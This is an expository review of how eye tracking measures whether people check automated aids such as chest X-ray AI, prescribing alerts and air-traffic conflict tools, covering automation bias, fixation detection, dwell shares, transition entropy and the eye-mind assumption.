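# Eye-tracking measures of how people check automated displays and AI outputs

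## Automated aids, their errors and what an eye tracker records

Eye tracking measures where a person looks from moment to moment. Researchers use it to find out whether people check an automated system's output before acting on it. Here, an aid is any automated system that gives a person a recommendation, alarm, mark or answer, such as a control-room alarm, a program that marks suspicious spots on X-rays or a chatbot. The raw data are the information the person could use to judge the case without the aid, such as the X-ray itself or the source behind a chatbot's answer. Verification means comparing the aid's output with the raw data before acting.

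Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, describe a public clinic in Singapore where AI software analyses every chest X-ray, adds a heat map and a table of possible abnormalities, and labels the film normal or abnormal. If the label is "normal", the family doctor can accept it and send the patient home before any radiologist has read the film, or examine the image and ask a radiologist for an early report if something looks wrong. A radiologist eventually reads every film, by the following day for the "normal" ones, and the clinic can call a patient back. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes going further in the United Kingdom by having the software issue normal reports on its own, with a radiologist looking at the film only if a clinician asks.

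The aid can miss a problem or raise a false alarm by reporting one that does not exist. In a local test, the Singapore software flagged 93.2% of abnormal films (its sensitivity) and left 71.7% of normal films unflagged (its specificity), so it would miss about 7 of every 100 abnormal films and raise a false alarm on about 28 of every 100 normal ones. The balance between these errors depends partly on the abnormality score above which the software flags a film. The Singapore team lowered this threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 to reduce misses. Lowering the threshold also tends to increase false alarms, and some doctors at the clinic felt that the software reported too much.

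### Why the decision does not reveal the check

If the doctor accepts a "normal" label and the patient is healthy, the record of the decision shows only that the doctor agreed with a correct aid. That record would be the same whether the doctor studied the image for a minute or never looked at it.

This happens often, because a usable aid is usually right. In the Singapore test, 91.3% of the films that the software labelled normal were normal. If the errors fall independently, a run of ten such labels has about a 40% chance of containing no error, and over such a run the records can be identical whether a doctor inspects every film or none. The problem is worse where disease is rarer. The test's percentages imply that about half of its films were abnormal. If only one film in ten were abnormal, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 99% of the "normal" labels correct, and about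 90% of runs of ten such labels would contain no error.

Cases where the aid is wrong help somewhat, but they still do not establish whether a doctor checked the image. A doctor who follows a wrong label may have inspected the image carefully and misjudged it, while one who overrules it may distrust software or have heard something from the patient that the image could not show.

The usual scores share this weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, describes two: the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions in which the person agrees with the aid, and the switch fraction, which is the share in which the person changes an earlier answer after seeing the advice. A switch requires an earlier answer, so 90% of the studies in the review mainly had people judge the case alone before showing them the advice. Some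 clinical workflows use the same order. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in MASAI, a large Swedish-led mammography trial in which radiologists read each examination without the software's marks and then with them. The procedure is a good test of whether advice changes people's answers, but because it makes everyone examine the raw data before the advice appears, it provides little evidence of whether they would do so with a "normal" label already on the screen.

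Research on AI advisors that organisations offer to consumers has a similar gap. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), nearly every study measures reliance, but studies often don't measure verification.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons not to rely only on what people say about whether they checked. Self-reports can be unreliable. Asking people to think aloud while they work adds to their mental load and can change how they do the task. An eye tracker records their gaze as they work and requires no commentary from them.

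### Automation bias, complacency and two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an aid's output without enough regard to contrary or missing evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) notes that aviation researchers described it first and that others later documented it in medicine. Conti and colleagues give an invented example from breast screening. On a busy day, the software marks nothing on a mammogram, and the radiologist signs it off as negative without looking closely. Both have missed a small mass with spiky edges.

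An older definition by Mosier and colleagues is still in use, and *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024) quotes it. It describes people who use an aid's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a rule of thumb. An eye tracker captures the seeking better than the processing, because seeking information on a display mostly involves moving the eyes, and the camera cannot record how people process what they see.

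Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than the task requires. For example, an operator might steer a vehicle by hand while an automatic system monitors the engine gauges. If safe operation requires checking the gauges every minute and the operator checks them every five, the operator is complacent, even if the engine runs perfectly. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) associate complacency with situations like this, in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Earlier research had typically treated complacency and automation bias separately, but they proposed a single model, based on attention, to explain both.

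Either tendency can lead to mistakes, which are classed as omission or commission errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, and a commission error is following a wrong recommendation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) studied both kinds in prescribing software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions. A doctor using such software makes an omission error by signing a dangerous prescription when no warning appears, and a commission error by changing a prescription that was fine because of a false warning.

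An omission error thus usually starts with a miss by the aid, and a commission error often starts with a false alarm. A wrong "normal" label could count as either, since the doctor follows the aid's statement and also overlooks a problem the aid did not report. Treating it as an omission error is simplest, because the harm comes from the unreported problem.

People also overlook dangerous prescriptions when they have no software, so the prescribing study included a condition without warnings. Errors in excess of that baseline point to the aid's influence. Definitions of "commission error" vary. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) reserves the term for clinicians who follow incorrect advice although they already have information that contradicts it. An error count cannot separate these clinicians from those who never came across that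 information, but a gaze record can at least show whether they looked at it.

### The eye and the tracker

Gaze is informative because people see sharply in only a small part of the visual field. The fovea, at the centre of the retina, covers roughly the central two degrees, according to *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* (2014). Degrees of visual angle measure how large something appears from the eye. At a distance of 60 cm, one degree spans about 1 cm, so the sharp patch on a monitor is about 2 cm wide. *Perception and Action in Sports* (2020) compares this patch to a thumbnail at arm's length. Vision becomes steadily more blurred beyond it but remains sensitive to motion. A person may notice a flashing alarm without looking at it, but will generally have to look at the small figures beside it to read them.

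About three times a second, the eye makes a saccade, a rapid jump that generally lasts 20 to 50 milliseconds and during which people take in very little. The eye gathers detail during fixations, the pauses between saccades, which last 200 to 300 milliseconds on average. This limits how much anyone can inspect. An X-ray that fills 30 by 30 cm of a monitor has the area of nearly 300 foveal patches, and covering them all at three fixations a second would take more than a minute and a half. In ten seconds a reader has time for about thirty fixations, so it matters a good deal where they land.

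Most modern trackers film the eye. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes the common arrangement, in which lamps illuminate the eye with infrared light that the person cannot see. Software then finds the centre of the pupil and the corneal reflection, a bright glint on the clear front surface of the eye. *RELAY* (2025), a test of one tracker with an artificial eye, explains that the pupil looks dark when the lamp sits to one side of the camera, because the eye absorbs most of the light that enters. When the eye turns, the pupil shifts relative to the glint, and the tracker follows that shift.

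The shift does not by itself give a position on the screen. The direction in which an eye points differs slightly from the direction in which its owner is looking. Nyström, Hooge and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3*, explain that this difference varies from person to person and that no visible feature of the eye reveals it exactly. Researchers therefore usually calibrate the tracker for each person, who looks at a series of targets, typically between 1 and 13, at known positions. The software uses them to work out how the camera image relates to the screen. Write *v*ₓ and *v*ᵧ for the horizontal and vertical distances from the glint to the centre of the pupil. A simple version of the conversion estimates the gaze position (*g*ₓ, *g*ᵧ) as

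*g*ₓ = *a*₀ + *a*₁*v*ₓ + *a*₂*v*ᵧ

*g*ᵧ = *b*₀ + *b*₁*v*ₓ + *b*₂*v*ᵧ

Each target gives a known value for both coordinates, so three targets not on one line are enough to determine the six constants. With more targets, the software can add curved terms and average out small lapses in where the person looked. This assumes that people look at the targets when asked. Further targets then show how far the estimates are from the true positions, an error that differs considerably between devices and setups.

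A screen-mounted tracker lets the head move within a limited space and reports gaze as a point on the screen. As long as the display stays still, each point corresponds to the same content, so researchers can easily add up how long someone looked at the aid's label and how long at the image. Scrolling or zooming changes the content at each point, so researchers then also need a record of what was on the screen at each moment.

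Eye-tracking glasses suit people who move about. They have cameras that film the eyes and another that films the scene in front of the wearer, and they report gaze as a point in the scene video. Researchers must then identify the object at that point, either by reviewing the video themselves or by using object-recognition software. Nagendran and colleagues used such glasses with doctors in a simulated intensive-care room, who could look at a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart or the AI's display. Most glasses record 50 or 60 gaze positions a second, according to *Synchronizing eye tracking and optical motion capture* (2018). That is ample for telling which object a person fixated, because even at 30 a second, a fixation lasting a tenth of a second yields three positions close together.

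To use gaze positions as evidence of checking, researchers draw areas of interest, such as one box around the recommendation and another around the raw data, and assign each fixation to the area where it falls. Dwell is the time the gaze spends in an area. Researchers then use fixation counts, shares of time and moves between areas to score verification.

Researchers disagree about what those scores show. The most direct interpretation is that a person who looks less at the raw data is checking less. Critics reply that the number of looks means little without knowing how many the task required, since a gauge that rarely changes needs few. Others doubt the link between looking and checking altogether, because a radiologist can look directly at a tumour without recognising it.

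## How gaze records become verification scores

Researchers turn an eye tracker's gaze positions, called samples, into a verification score in several stages. Each stage involves choices, some of which change the score.

### From samples to fixations

Salvucci and Goldberg (2000), in *Identifying Fixations and Saccades in Eye-Tracking Protocols*, describe two simple methods that researchers still use. The velocity-threshold method, or I-VT, relies on the eye being nearly still during a fixation and fast during a saccade. For each sample *k*, the software computes the speed of the gaze since the sample before it:

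*v*ₖ = *d*(*g*ₖ, *g*ₖ₋₁) / Δ*t*

Here *d* is the distance between the two gaze positions in degrees of visual angle and Δ*t* is the time between them. The software assigns samples below a chosen speed to fixations and faster ones to saccades. It merges each unbroken run of slow samples into one fixation, places it at the run's average position and stores its start time and duration.

Salvucci and Goldberg cite 20 degrees a second as one threshold. At 60 samples a second, that is a third of a degree between samples, or about 3.5 mm on a screen 60 cm away. If the tracker's readings jitter by that much, I-VT breaks one steady look into several. In Salvucci and Goldberg's sample recording, I-VT reports four fixations where there were probably one or two.

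The dispersion-threshold method, or I-DT, ignores speed and searches for samples that lie close together. The software starts with a window that just holds the shortest fixation allowed, usually 100 to 200 milliseconds, and computes the spread of the samples in it:

*D* = (max *x* − min *x*) + (max *y* − min *y*)

If *D* exceeds a threshold, typically half a degree to one degree, the window moves forward by one sample. Otherwise the window grows until *D* passes the threshold, and the samples up to that point form one fixation. Suppose six samples, covering 100 milliseconds, spread over 0.3 degrees horizontally and 0.2 vertically. *D* is 0.5 degrees, so with a threshold of one degree a fixation has begun. It ends when the eye jumps to a label three degrees away. The minimum duration prevents most of the short fragments that I-VT produces, but a low threshold combined with a long minimum can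 leave no fixations at all.

Neither method is reliably better. Nir and Deouell (2026), in *Systematic classification differences across eye movement detection algorithms*, compared seven detectors with fixations that experts had marked by hand in recordings of people viewing pictures. In one set of recordings, I-VT located the start of 92% of the fixations that one expert had marked, to within about 40 milliseconds, and I-DT located 39%. In a second set, from a different tracker, I-DT beat I-VT on most measures, although the settings were the same. A detector that adjusts its speed threshold to each recording did well on both sets. Fixation counts from laboratories that used different settings are therefore hard to compare. *Introducing the kollaR package*, which presents software for plotting gaze data, suggests plotting the same stretches of data under several thresholds to see whether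 the fixations change.

Scores based on time are less sensitive to all this, because splitting a fixation in two hardly changes its total duration. In *Evaluation of eye tracking for a decision support application*, Visweswaran, King and colleagues (2021) had eleven intensive-care doctors review patient records and then tick the items that mattered. The researchers tried five ways of computing how long each doctor had looked at each item, and treated long looks as a sign of relevance. I-VT and a method that added up all the samples in each area without identifying fixations both agreed with the ticks 69% of the time. This agreement is modest, and even under the most precise method, the doctors had ticked only 53% of the items that their gaze suggested were relevant.

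### From fixations to visits

The software usually assigns a fixation to the area that contains the fixation's centre. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, asked 54 people to judge factual claims, sometimes with advice from an AI. They drew one area around the claim and its evidence, one around the advice and one around the rating panel. Since the claim and the evidence share an area, time spent rereading the claim counts as time on the evidence. Smaller areas would separate them, but the tracker's error limits how small an area can usefully be on a dense screen.

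Researchers also need a rule for lost samples. Sun and colleagues discarded trials in which less than 80% of the gaze data were valid. *Modeling Learner–Technology Interaction Through Multilevel Gaze Transition Dynamics to Inform Usability* (Weng, Lu and Yang, 2026), which recorded seven students using an online biology lesson, instead filled each gap with the last known position. Filling gaps keeps more data but counts the lost time as time spent looking at whatever the person looked at last. Suppose a tracker records 2,000 milliseconds of gaze, 750 of them on a recommendation, and loses the eye for another 500 milliseconds just after the person looks at the recommendation. Filling the gap raises the recommendation's share of the time from 37.5% (750 of 2,000) to 50% (1,250 of 2,500).

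A hypothetical screen has four panels: A shows the aid's recommendation, R1 and R2 show raw data, and B holds the buttons for accepting or rejecting the recommendation. Judging the case properly requires both R1 and R2. Viewer 1 makes eight fixations, in this order: A (300 ms), A (200 ms), R1 (400 ms), A (250 ms), R2 (350 ms), R2 (150 ms), R1 (250 ms) and B (100 ms). Viewer 2 makes three: A (750 ms), R1 (1,150 ms) and B (100 ms). Both trials last two seconds, excluding the brief saccades.

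Consecutive fixations in the same panel count as one visit, so Viewer 1 makes six visits (A, R1, A, R2, R1 and B) and Viewer 2 makes three.

### Counts and times

The fixation count *f*ᵢ is the number of fixations in panel *i*, and the fixation rate is *f*ᵢ / *T*, where *T* is the length of the trial. Viewer 1 fixates the raw data four times (2 per second) and Viewer 2 once (0.5 per second). Viewer 1 may have inspected more details, but text also takes more fixations to read than a dial, and a noisy recording could have split Viewer 2's one long fixation into four.

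Dwell share compares times instead. If *t*ᵢ is the total duration of the fixations in panel *i*, then

*s*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ / Σⱼ *t*ⱼ

where the sum runs over all panels. For Viewer 1, A receives 750 of 2,000 milliseconds, or 37.5%. The raw data receive 57.5% and the buttons 5%. Viewer 2 has exactly the same shares and never looked at R2. Reporting the raw-data panels separately exposes that gap, since Viewer 1 gave them 32.5% and 25% and Viewer 2 gave them 57.5% and nothing. It still leaves out the order of the looks, which is the criticism that *Visual scanning strategies in the cockpit are modulated by pilots' expertise* makes of measures averaged over time. A share also says nothing about the amount of looking. In a two-second trial 57.5% is barely more than a second, and in a minute-long trial it is more than half a minute.

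Time to first fixation is the delay between the start of the trial and the first fixation in a panel. Viewer 1 reaches R1 after 500 milliseconds and R2 after 1,150. Viewer 2 reaches R1 after 750 milliseconds but never looks at R2, so has no value for it. Averaging only the people who looked can mislead. If one person in ten looks at R2, after one second, and the other nine never do, the average is one second. The average should be reported with the number of people who never looked.

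Return visits are the visits to a panel after the first, so a panel with *m* visits has *m* − 1 returns. Viewer 1 returns once to A and once to R1, and Viewer 2 makes no returns. A return may mean that the person is comparing two values, or that they forgot the first value or could not read it. Weng and colleagues note a similar ambiguity in fixation counts, where many fixations can reflect either interest or difficulty.

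Coverage of the required sources is

*C* = (required sources fixated at least once) / (required sources)

which is 100% for Viewer 1 and 50% for Viewer 2. To use it, researchers must know what a proper check requires. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, built this knowledge into their task, a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. For most faults, a participant could verify the diagnosis by opening two to four specific readings. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, so the researchers recorded clicks and had no need of an eye tracker.

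Weng and colleagues compute coverage over every area on the page, so their score measures how much of the page a viewer looked at, not how many of the required sources. Viewer 2 scores 75% by this measure, which includes credit for looking at the buttons. Coverage of the required sources is closer to verification, but a single short fixation on each source is enough for a perfect score. Low coverage is therefore good evidence of an incomplete check, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the viewer checked everything.

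### Moves between panels

To preserve some of the order, researchers count the moves from each panel to each other panel in a transition matrix. Viewer 1's matrix has five moves:

| From | To A | To R1 | To R2 | To B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R1 | 1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| R2 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Write *n*(i→j) for the number of moves from panel *i* to panel *j*. Dividing each count by the total of its row gives the probability of going to *j* on leaving *i*:

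*p*(i→j) = *n*(i→j) / Σₖ *n*(i→k)

Viewer 1 leaves A twice, once for R1 and once for R2, so each of those moves has a probability of one half.

The number of cross-checks is the sum of the cells that join the recommendation to the raw data, in either direction:

*X* = *n*(A→R1) + *n*(R1→A) + *n*(A→R2) + *n*(R2→A)

Viewer 1 makes three cross-checks and Viewer 2 makes one. Dividing *X* by the length of the trial gives rates of 90 and 30 a minute. This score is the closest so far to the definition of verification, because comparing two things on a screen usually involves looking from one to the other.

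The number of such moves in a comparison depends on the material. A doctor who reads the single word "normal" can remember it while studying the X-ray for a minute, so this thorough inspection counts as only one cross-check. With a table of twelve possible findings, the same doctor may look back and forth a dozen times. The count also leaves out Viewer 1's move from R2 to R1, although an operator may discover that the aid is wrong by comparing two instruments.

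Research on interface design has long treated frequent gaze moves between areas as a possible sign of poor screen layout. Weng and colleagues describe an experiment by Goldberg and Kotval in which a badly organised interface led to more fixations and more varied moves between areas than a well organised one. A high cross-check rate could therefore come from a careful user or from a screen that scatters related information. This is mainly a problem when comparing different screens, rather than people who use the same screen.

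The treatment of blank space can also change the count. Suppose the gaze moves from A to an empty margin, stops there briefly and goes on to R1. Software that ignores the margin counts one cross-check, but if the margin is treated as an area, as Weng and colleagues do, there are two moves and neither is a cross-check. They also count every change of area from one sample to the next, without first detecting fixations, and obtain between 1.8 and 3.5 changes a second. The eye makes only about three saccades a second, and many of those stay within an area, so the higher rates probably include jitter across borders and areas that the gaze merely crossed. Salvucci and Goldberg warned of a related problem, in which samples from a saccade through a large area are mistaken for a fixation.

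### Gaze transition entropy

Entropy summarises the whole matrix in one number. Gaze transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next panel from the current one:

*H* = − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σⱼ *p*(i→j) log₂ *p*(i→j)

The weight *w*ᵢ is the share of all observed departures that start from panel *i*, and impossible moves contribute nothing. From A, Viewer 1 goes to R1 or R2 with equal probability. That is as uncertain as a coin toss, or 1 bit. The moves from R1, one to A and one to B, also give 1 bit. The only move from R2 leads to R1, which gives 0. Two of the five departures start at A, two at R1 and one at R2, so

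*H* = 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 bits.

Viewer 2 always has one possible next panel, and the entropy is 0.

Different studies use different formulas under similar names. Weng and colleagues weight each panel by the time spent in it. *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance*, a study of pilots' gaze in an error-detection task, weights each panel by its number of visits. According to *Towards Modeling Situational Awareness Through Visual Attention in Clinical Simulations* (2026), earlier studies typically also counted successive fixations in the same area as moves. *Predicting Turn-Taking Outcomes in Multi-Party Conversation* (2026) drops the weights and computes the entropy of the pairs themselves, so that it depends on how many different moves occur and how often. Applied to the two viewers, these rules give the following results in bits:

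| Rule | Viewer 1 | Viewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight by departures | 0.80 | 0 |
| Weight by gaze time | 0.70 | 0 |
| Weight by visits | 0.67 | 0 |
| Weight by departures, counting repeated fixations in a panel | 1.25 | 0 |
| Entropy of the pairs | 2.32 | 1.00 |

Many studies also report stationary entropy, which measures how evenly the gaze spreads over the areas, regardless of order. Calculated from dwell shares over the four separate panels, it is 1.77 bits for Viewer 1 and 1.21 bits for Viewer 2. *Strategic Gaze* (2026), a study of people playing a game, calculates it from the long-run behaviour implied by the transition matrix. That method suits a long session in which the gaze keeps circulating, but not a short decision that ends at the buttons, because neither viewer ever leaves B. If the calculation treats B as a place where the gaze stays, all of the long-run gaze is on B and both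 viewers score zero.

The larger problem is that entropy does not depend on what the panels contain. A person who keeps looking back and forth between A and R1 cross-checks with every move but has an entropy of zero. Someone whose gaze wanders between the buttons, a clock and a logo can score high without checking anything.

Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, show that other tasks affect the entropy score. Students used a joystick to keep a moving target in a square, answered radio messages, and watched gauges with the help of a warning system that was 70% reliable. When the target became harder to control, average entropy fell from 0.23 to 0.19. Average entropy was 0.22 among students who received sixteen radio messages and 0.19 among those who received four. The radio messages changed the score about as much as the harder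 tracking did, although they were unrelated to checking the warning system.

Entropy also needs a lot of data. Four panels allow twelve different moves, and Viewer 1 made five of them. Ten panels would allow ninety. *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving* warns that adding areas leaves more cells of the matrix empty and makes the estimate unstable. A panel that the gaze leaves only once, such as R2, adds zero entropy whatever the person's habits are. Weng and colleagues require at least ten moves before they compute transition entropy, and neither viewer here made that many. For short decisions, the plain cross-check count is easier to interpret and more stable.

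### Correcting for the size of areas and the length of trials

Large areas attract more gaze by chance. If someone's gaze landed at random, a panel that filled 40% of the screen would receive about 40% of the viewing time. Dividing the actual share by the chance share gives a ratio:

*Q*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ

where *e*ᵢ is the fraction of the view that area *i* fills. A ratio of 1 is what random looking would produce. Suppose that A fills 10% of the screen and the two raw-data panels fill 80% between them. Both viewers then have a ratio of 3.75 for A and 0.72 for the raw data. They spend most of their time on the raw data, but less than the size of those panels would predict.

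With eye-tracking glasses, the chance share changes as the wearer moves, so Nagendran and colleagues used the fraction of the doctor's view that each object occupied. They found ratios of 12.5 for the vital-signs monitor and 1.3 for the patient mannequin. These ratios do not rank the objects by importance, because the highest possible ratio depends on an object's size. The ratio cannot exceed 1 / *e*ᵢ, where *e*ᵢ is the chance share, so an object that fills half the view can reach only 2, while one that fills a twentieth can reach 20. The correction also assumes that every part of the view needs equal attention, although the large dark margins of a chest X-ray need almost none and a small table of laboratory values may need a great deal.

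Cross-checks also have a chance level. Of the twelve possible moves among four panels, four are between A and the raw data. If all twelve were equally likely, a third of a viewer's moves would be cross-checks. For Viewer 1, the proportion is three in five. On a screen with only two panels, one for the recommendation and one for the raw data, every move is a cross-check, so the proportion can't be used to measure checking.

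Longer trials allow more fixations, more returns and more complete coverage. Dividing the counts by time corrects for this but can overcorrect. Someone who makes three cross-checks in ten seconds has a rate of 18 a minute. If the same person then spends twenty seconds typing a comment, the rate falls to 6, although the check was just as good. Coverage can't sensibly be divided by time. Researchers can avoid some of these distortions by reporting both the count per case and the rate. They can also end the measurement when the person acts on the recommendation, because later looks at the raw data come too late to be verification.

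### Before or after the recommendation

When the measurement starts matters as much as when it ends. Looking at the raw data before seeing the recommendation is independent assessment, while looking at them afterwards may be checking. Viewer 3 looks at R1 for 600 milliseconds, then R2 for 550, A for 750 and B for 100. The dwell shares are again 57.5% for the raw data, 37.5% for A and 5% for B. Coverage is complete and there is one cross-check, from R2 to A, but Viewer 3 looks at no raw data after reading the recommendation.

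Calculating the scores separately before and after the first fixation on A distinguishes the three viewers. After that fixation, Viewer 1 covers both required sources, Viewer 2 covers one and Viewer 3 covers none. The direction of the cross-checks also helps distinguish them, since Viewer 1 moves from A to the raw data twice, Viewer 2 once and Viewer 3 never.

Viewer 3 had already formed an opinion and could compare the recommendation with it from memory. That may make Viewer 3 more likely to notice a wrong recommendation than Viewer 2, who read the answer first and then examined half of the data, so Viewer 3 was not necessarily the most careless. A low score for looks after the recommendation is more worrying when there were also few looks before it, so researchers need both figures.

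Some experiments fix the order in which people see the raw data and the AI's output. Nagendran and colleagues asked doctors to choose drug doses, then showed them the AI's recommendation and asked them to confirm or change the doses. The gaze record can therefore be split into looks before and after the recommendation appeared. This arrangement can also serve as a safeguard, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes as cognitive forcing, a technique in which people must commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Because people need the raw data to reach that first answer, only their later looks at it are voluntary.

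*Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* isolated the verification stage by recording clinicians' gaze as they checked diagnoses they had already made from heart tracings. With a checklist, they spent more time and looked at more places than with a general prompt to think analytically. They corrected about one error for every six tracings and took about 30 seconds longer on each tracing. But these clinicians were checking their own diagnoses, and people may treat an aid's answer differently. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* examines whether people reading X-rays with AI assistance go back to the original image when the AI's output deserves scrutiny.

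When the recommendation is on the screen from the start, the first fixation on it only approximately marks when the person learns what it says. People can notice a red warning or a large coloured box in their peripheral vision and know roughly what the aid has concluded before they look at it directly. Looks at the raw data that seem to come before the recommendation may therefore be checks of it. If researchers hide the recommendation until the person asks for it, they know when the person first sees it, but they change the task they set out to study.

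## The view that fewer looks at the raw data mean less checking

The simplest way to read a gaze record is to treat looks at the raw data as checks, so that fewer looks mean less checking. One argument for this is that people see fine detail only near where they are looking. A nodule 5 mm wide on a chest X-ray spans only about half a degree from 60 cm, so a reader has to look at or near it to examine it. Ten seconds of fixations can cover at most about a tenth of a film 30 cm square. A doctor who accepts a "normal" label after ten seconds therefore cannot have examined most of the film in detail, even if the doctor remembers doing so. The argument does not show that more looks mean better checking, since a doctor who looks straight at the nodule may still fail to recognise it.

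Eye tracking also gives an early warning that someone has stopped looking at the raw data. Suppose a doctor receives twenty "normal" labels a day and 99% of them are correct. On average, one label is wrong every five working days, so it takes about fifty working days to collect ten cases in which the doctor should overrule the label. An eye tracker records twenty cases on the first day. If the doctor has stopped looking at the films, those records will show it by that evening, even though there is an 82% chance that all of that day's labels were correct.

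Eye tracking does not require the doctor to answer questions or interrupt the work. Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, recorded 24 novices working through six 16-minute radar scenarios. They describe eye data as a single unobtrusive measure of both overall mental workload and where attention is going from moment to moment. But people know that a camera is filming their eyes and may check more than they otherwise would, so laboratory estimates of neglect are probably too low.

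### The eye-mind assumption

The theory behind this use of gaze comes from research on reading. Just and Carpenter (1980) made two assumptions, which Kliegl, Olson and Davidson (1982) summarise and criticise in *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes*. The eye-mind assumption is that readers process only the word they are fixating, and the immediacy assumption is that they complete all the processing they can before the eye moves on. Both must hold for the time spent on a word to measure how much processing it requires. If readers were still processing one word while looking at the next, researchers would attribute that time to the wrong word.

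Just and Carpenter tested the theory on 14 students who read short science passages from *Newsweek* and *Time*. *Real Reading Behavior* (Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter, 1980) reports that the students spent longer on long and rare words, and on important parts of the text such as definitions. Each extra syllable added an estimated 52 milliseconds. The properties of the words together accounted for 72% of the variation in average gaze time from word to word. Thibadeau and colleagues concluded that "a person can read only what he looks at", because readers cannot extract the meaning of words in peripheral vision.

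As an exception, the same paper reports that readers often do not fixate "the", "of" and a few other common words. Kliegl and colleagues point out that Just and Carpenter's method gives a skipped word a processing time of zero, although readers may well have identified it without looking directly at it. Readers skip three-letter verbs less often than "the", so they apparently learn something about a short word before deciding whether to look at it. People probably do the same with displays. An operator can register that a large warning light is off without fixating it, but can hardly read a potassium value of 4.1 in a crowded table that way. A missing fixation is strong evidence of a missing check only when the detail is small and the person could not have guessed it.

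Kliegl and colleagues also question the 72%. They describe a computer simulation that scattered fixations semi-randomly over a text, with jumps of realistic length and no understanding of the words. Long words still received more gaze time because they are bigger targets. Averaging over more simulated readers raised the correlation between word length and gaze time from 0.47 with two readers to 0.77 with eight. Real readers do slow down for difficult words, but part of the fit came from word size and averaging. Studies of automated displays run the same risk when they average over many people and compare a large panel with a small one.

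Complacency researchers needed a measure of monitoring and chose gaze, adopting a looser form of the assumption that applied to instruments instead of words. *Attention Distribution While Detecting Conflicts between Converging Objects* (2020) states the "strong eye-mind hypothesis" for people watching a traffic display, which holds that where they fixate coincides with what they are mentally processing at that moment. If people look at the raw data less when an aid is working than when they do the job by hand, researchers infer that they have withdrawn attention from it. This drop in looking is central to the attention-based model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

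Inferring less checking from fewer looks does not require everything that Just and Carpenter assumed. Immediacy, for example, is implausible for a doctor who studies an X-ray and then thinks about what it showed while looking at the "accept" button. A count of looks at the X-ray is still useful in this case, because the doctor had to look at the X-ray to have anything to think about. Dwell time is less reliable, because the time spent thinking is recorded as time on the button.

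### Controllers whose aid missed a conflict

Air traffic control is a good setting for testing this view, because the raw data are on one display and a missed problem is easy to define. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) studied experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots and controllers share decisions about routes. The controllers had to detect conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together. An automated aid could point out these conflicts, but controllers could also find them on their own from the traffic on the radar display.

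In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and reported a lower mental workload with it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. The difficulty of the conflict cannot explain that difference. The aid made controllers more likely to commit an omission error, which here meant missing a conflict they could have found by themselves.

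Missing the conflict was also associated with fewer looks at the radar. This fits the sequence that supporters of the view would expect, in which people have reason to rely on an aid, look less at the raw data, and miss a problem that those data would have revealed. The participants were professionals doing a version of their own job, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

The comparison between controllers who caught the conflict and those who missed it is weaker than it first appears. A controller who notices two converging aircraft will keep looking at them to judge the danger and decide what to do, so some of the extra looks may result from detecting the conflict. Counting only the looks made before detection would remove this problem if the researchers also cut the other controllers' records at a comparable moment. The result also concerns a single conflict, so each controller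 contributes little more than one hit or miss. Careful controllers may also look more and detect more without the extra looks causing the detection.

Looks at the radar as a whole are a coarse measure too, because a controller can scan it constantly and still neglect the two aircraft that matter. The relevant part of the display is also not obvious in advance. *Attention Distribution While Detecting Conflicts between Converging Objects* describes an experiment by Hunter and Parush in which students watched two aircraft on converging paths. The students looked back and forth between the aircraft more than they looked towards the point where the paths would meet. A researcher who had drawn the area of interest around the meeting point would have recorded little checking. Hunter and Parush used a single scenario and a fairly inaccurate head-mounted tracker, so the preference may not hold for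 every geometry.

### Drivers' glances and what they say about trust

Few researchers can wait for an aid to fail, so many compare gaze with trust instead. Trust here is roughly the belief that the system will serve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain. The researchers reason that people who trust an aid see less need to check it. If people look at the raw data to check the aid, those who report more trust should look at the data less.

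Hergeth and colleagues (2016), in *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, tested this with 35 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself while participants worked on a visually demanding task unrelated to driving, so they had to look away from the task to monitor the car. The researchers counted how often participants looked away to monitor the car and compared the counts with participants' own ratings of trust. They distinguished dispositional trust (a person's general readiness to trust automation) from situational trust (which depends on the circumstances) and learned trust (which comes from experience with the system).

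People who trusted the automation more monitored it less often. Monitoring also declined over the session as trust increased. Because this decline happened within the same people, stable differences between them, such as a habit of looking around, cannot fully explain it. Boredom or growing absorption in the other task could still partly explain it, since both also increase with time.

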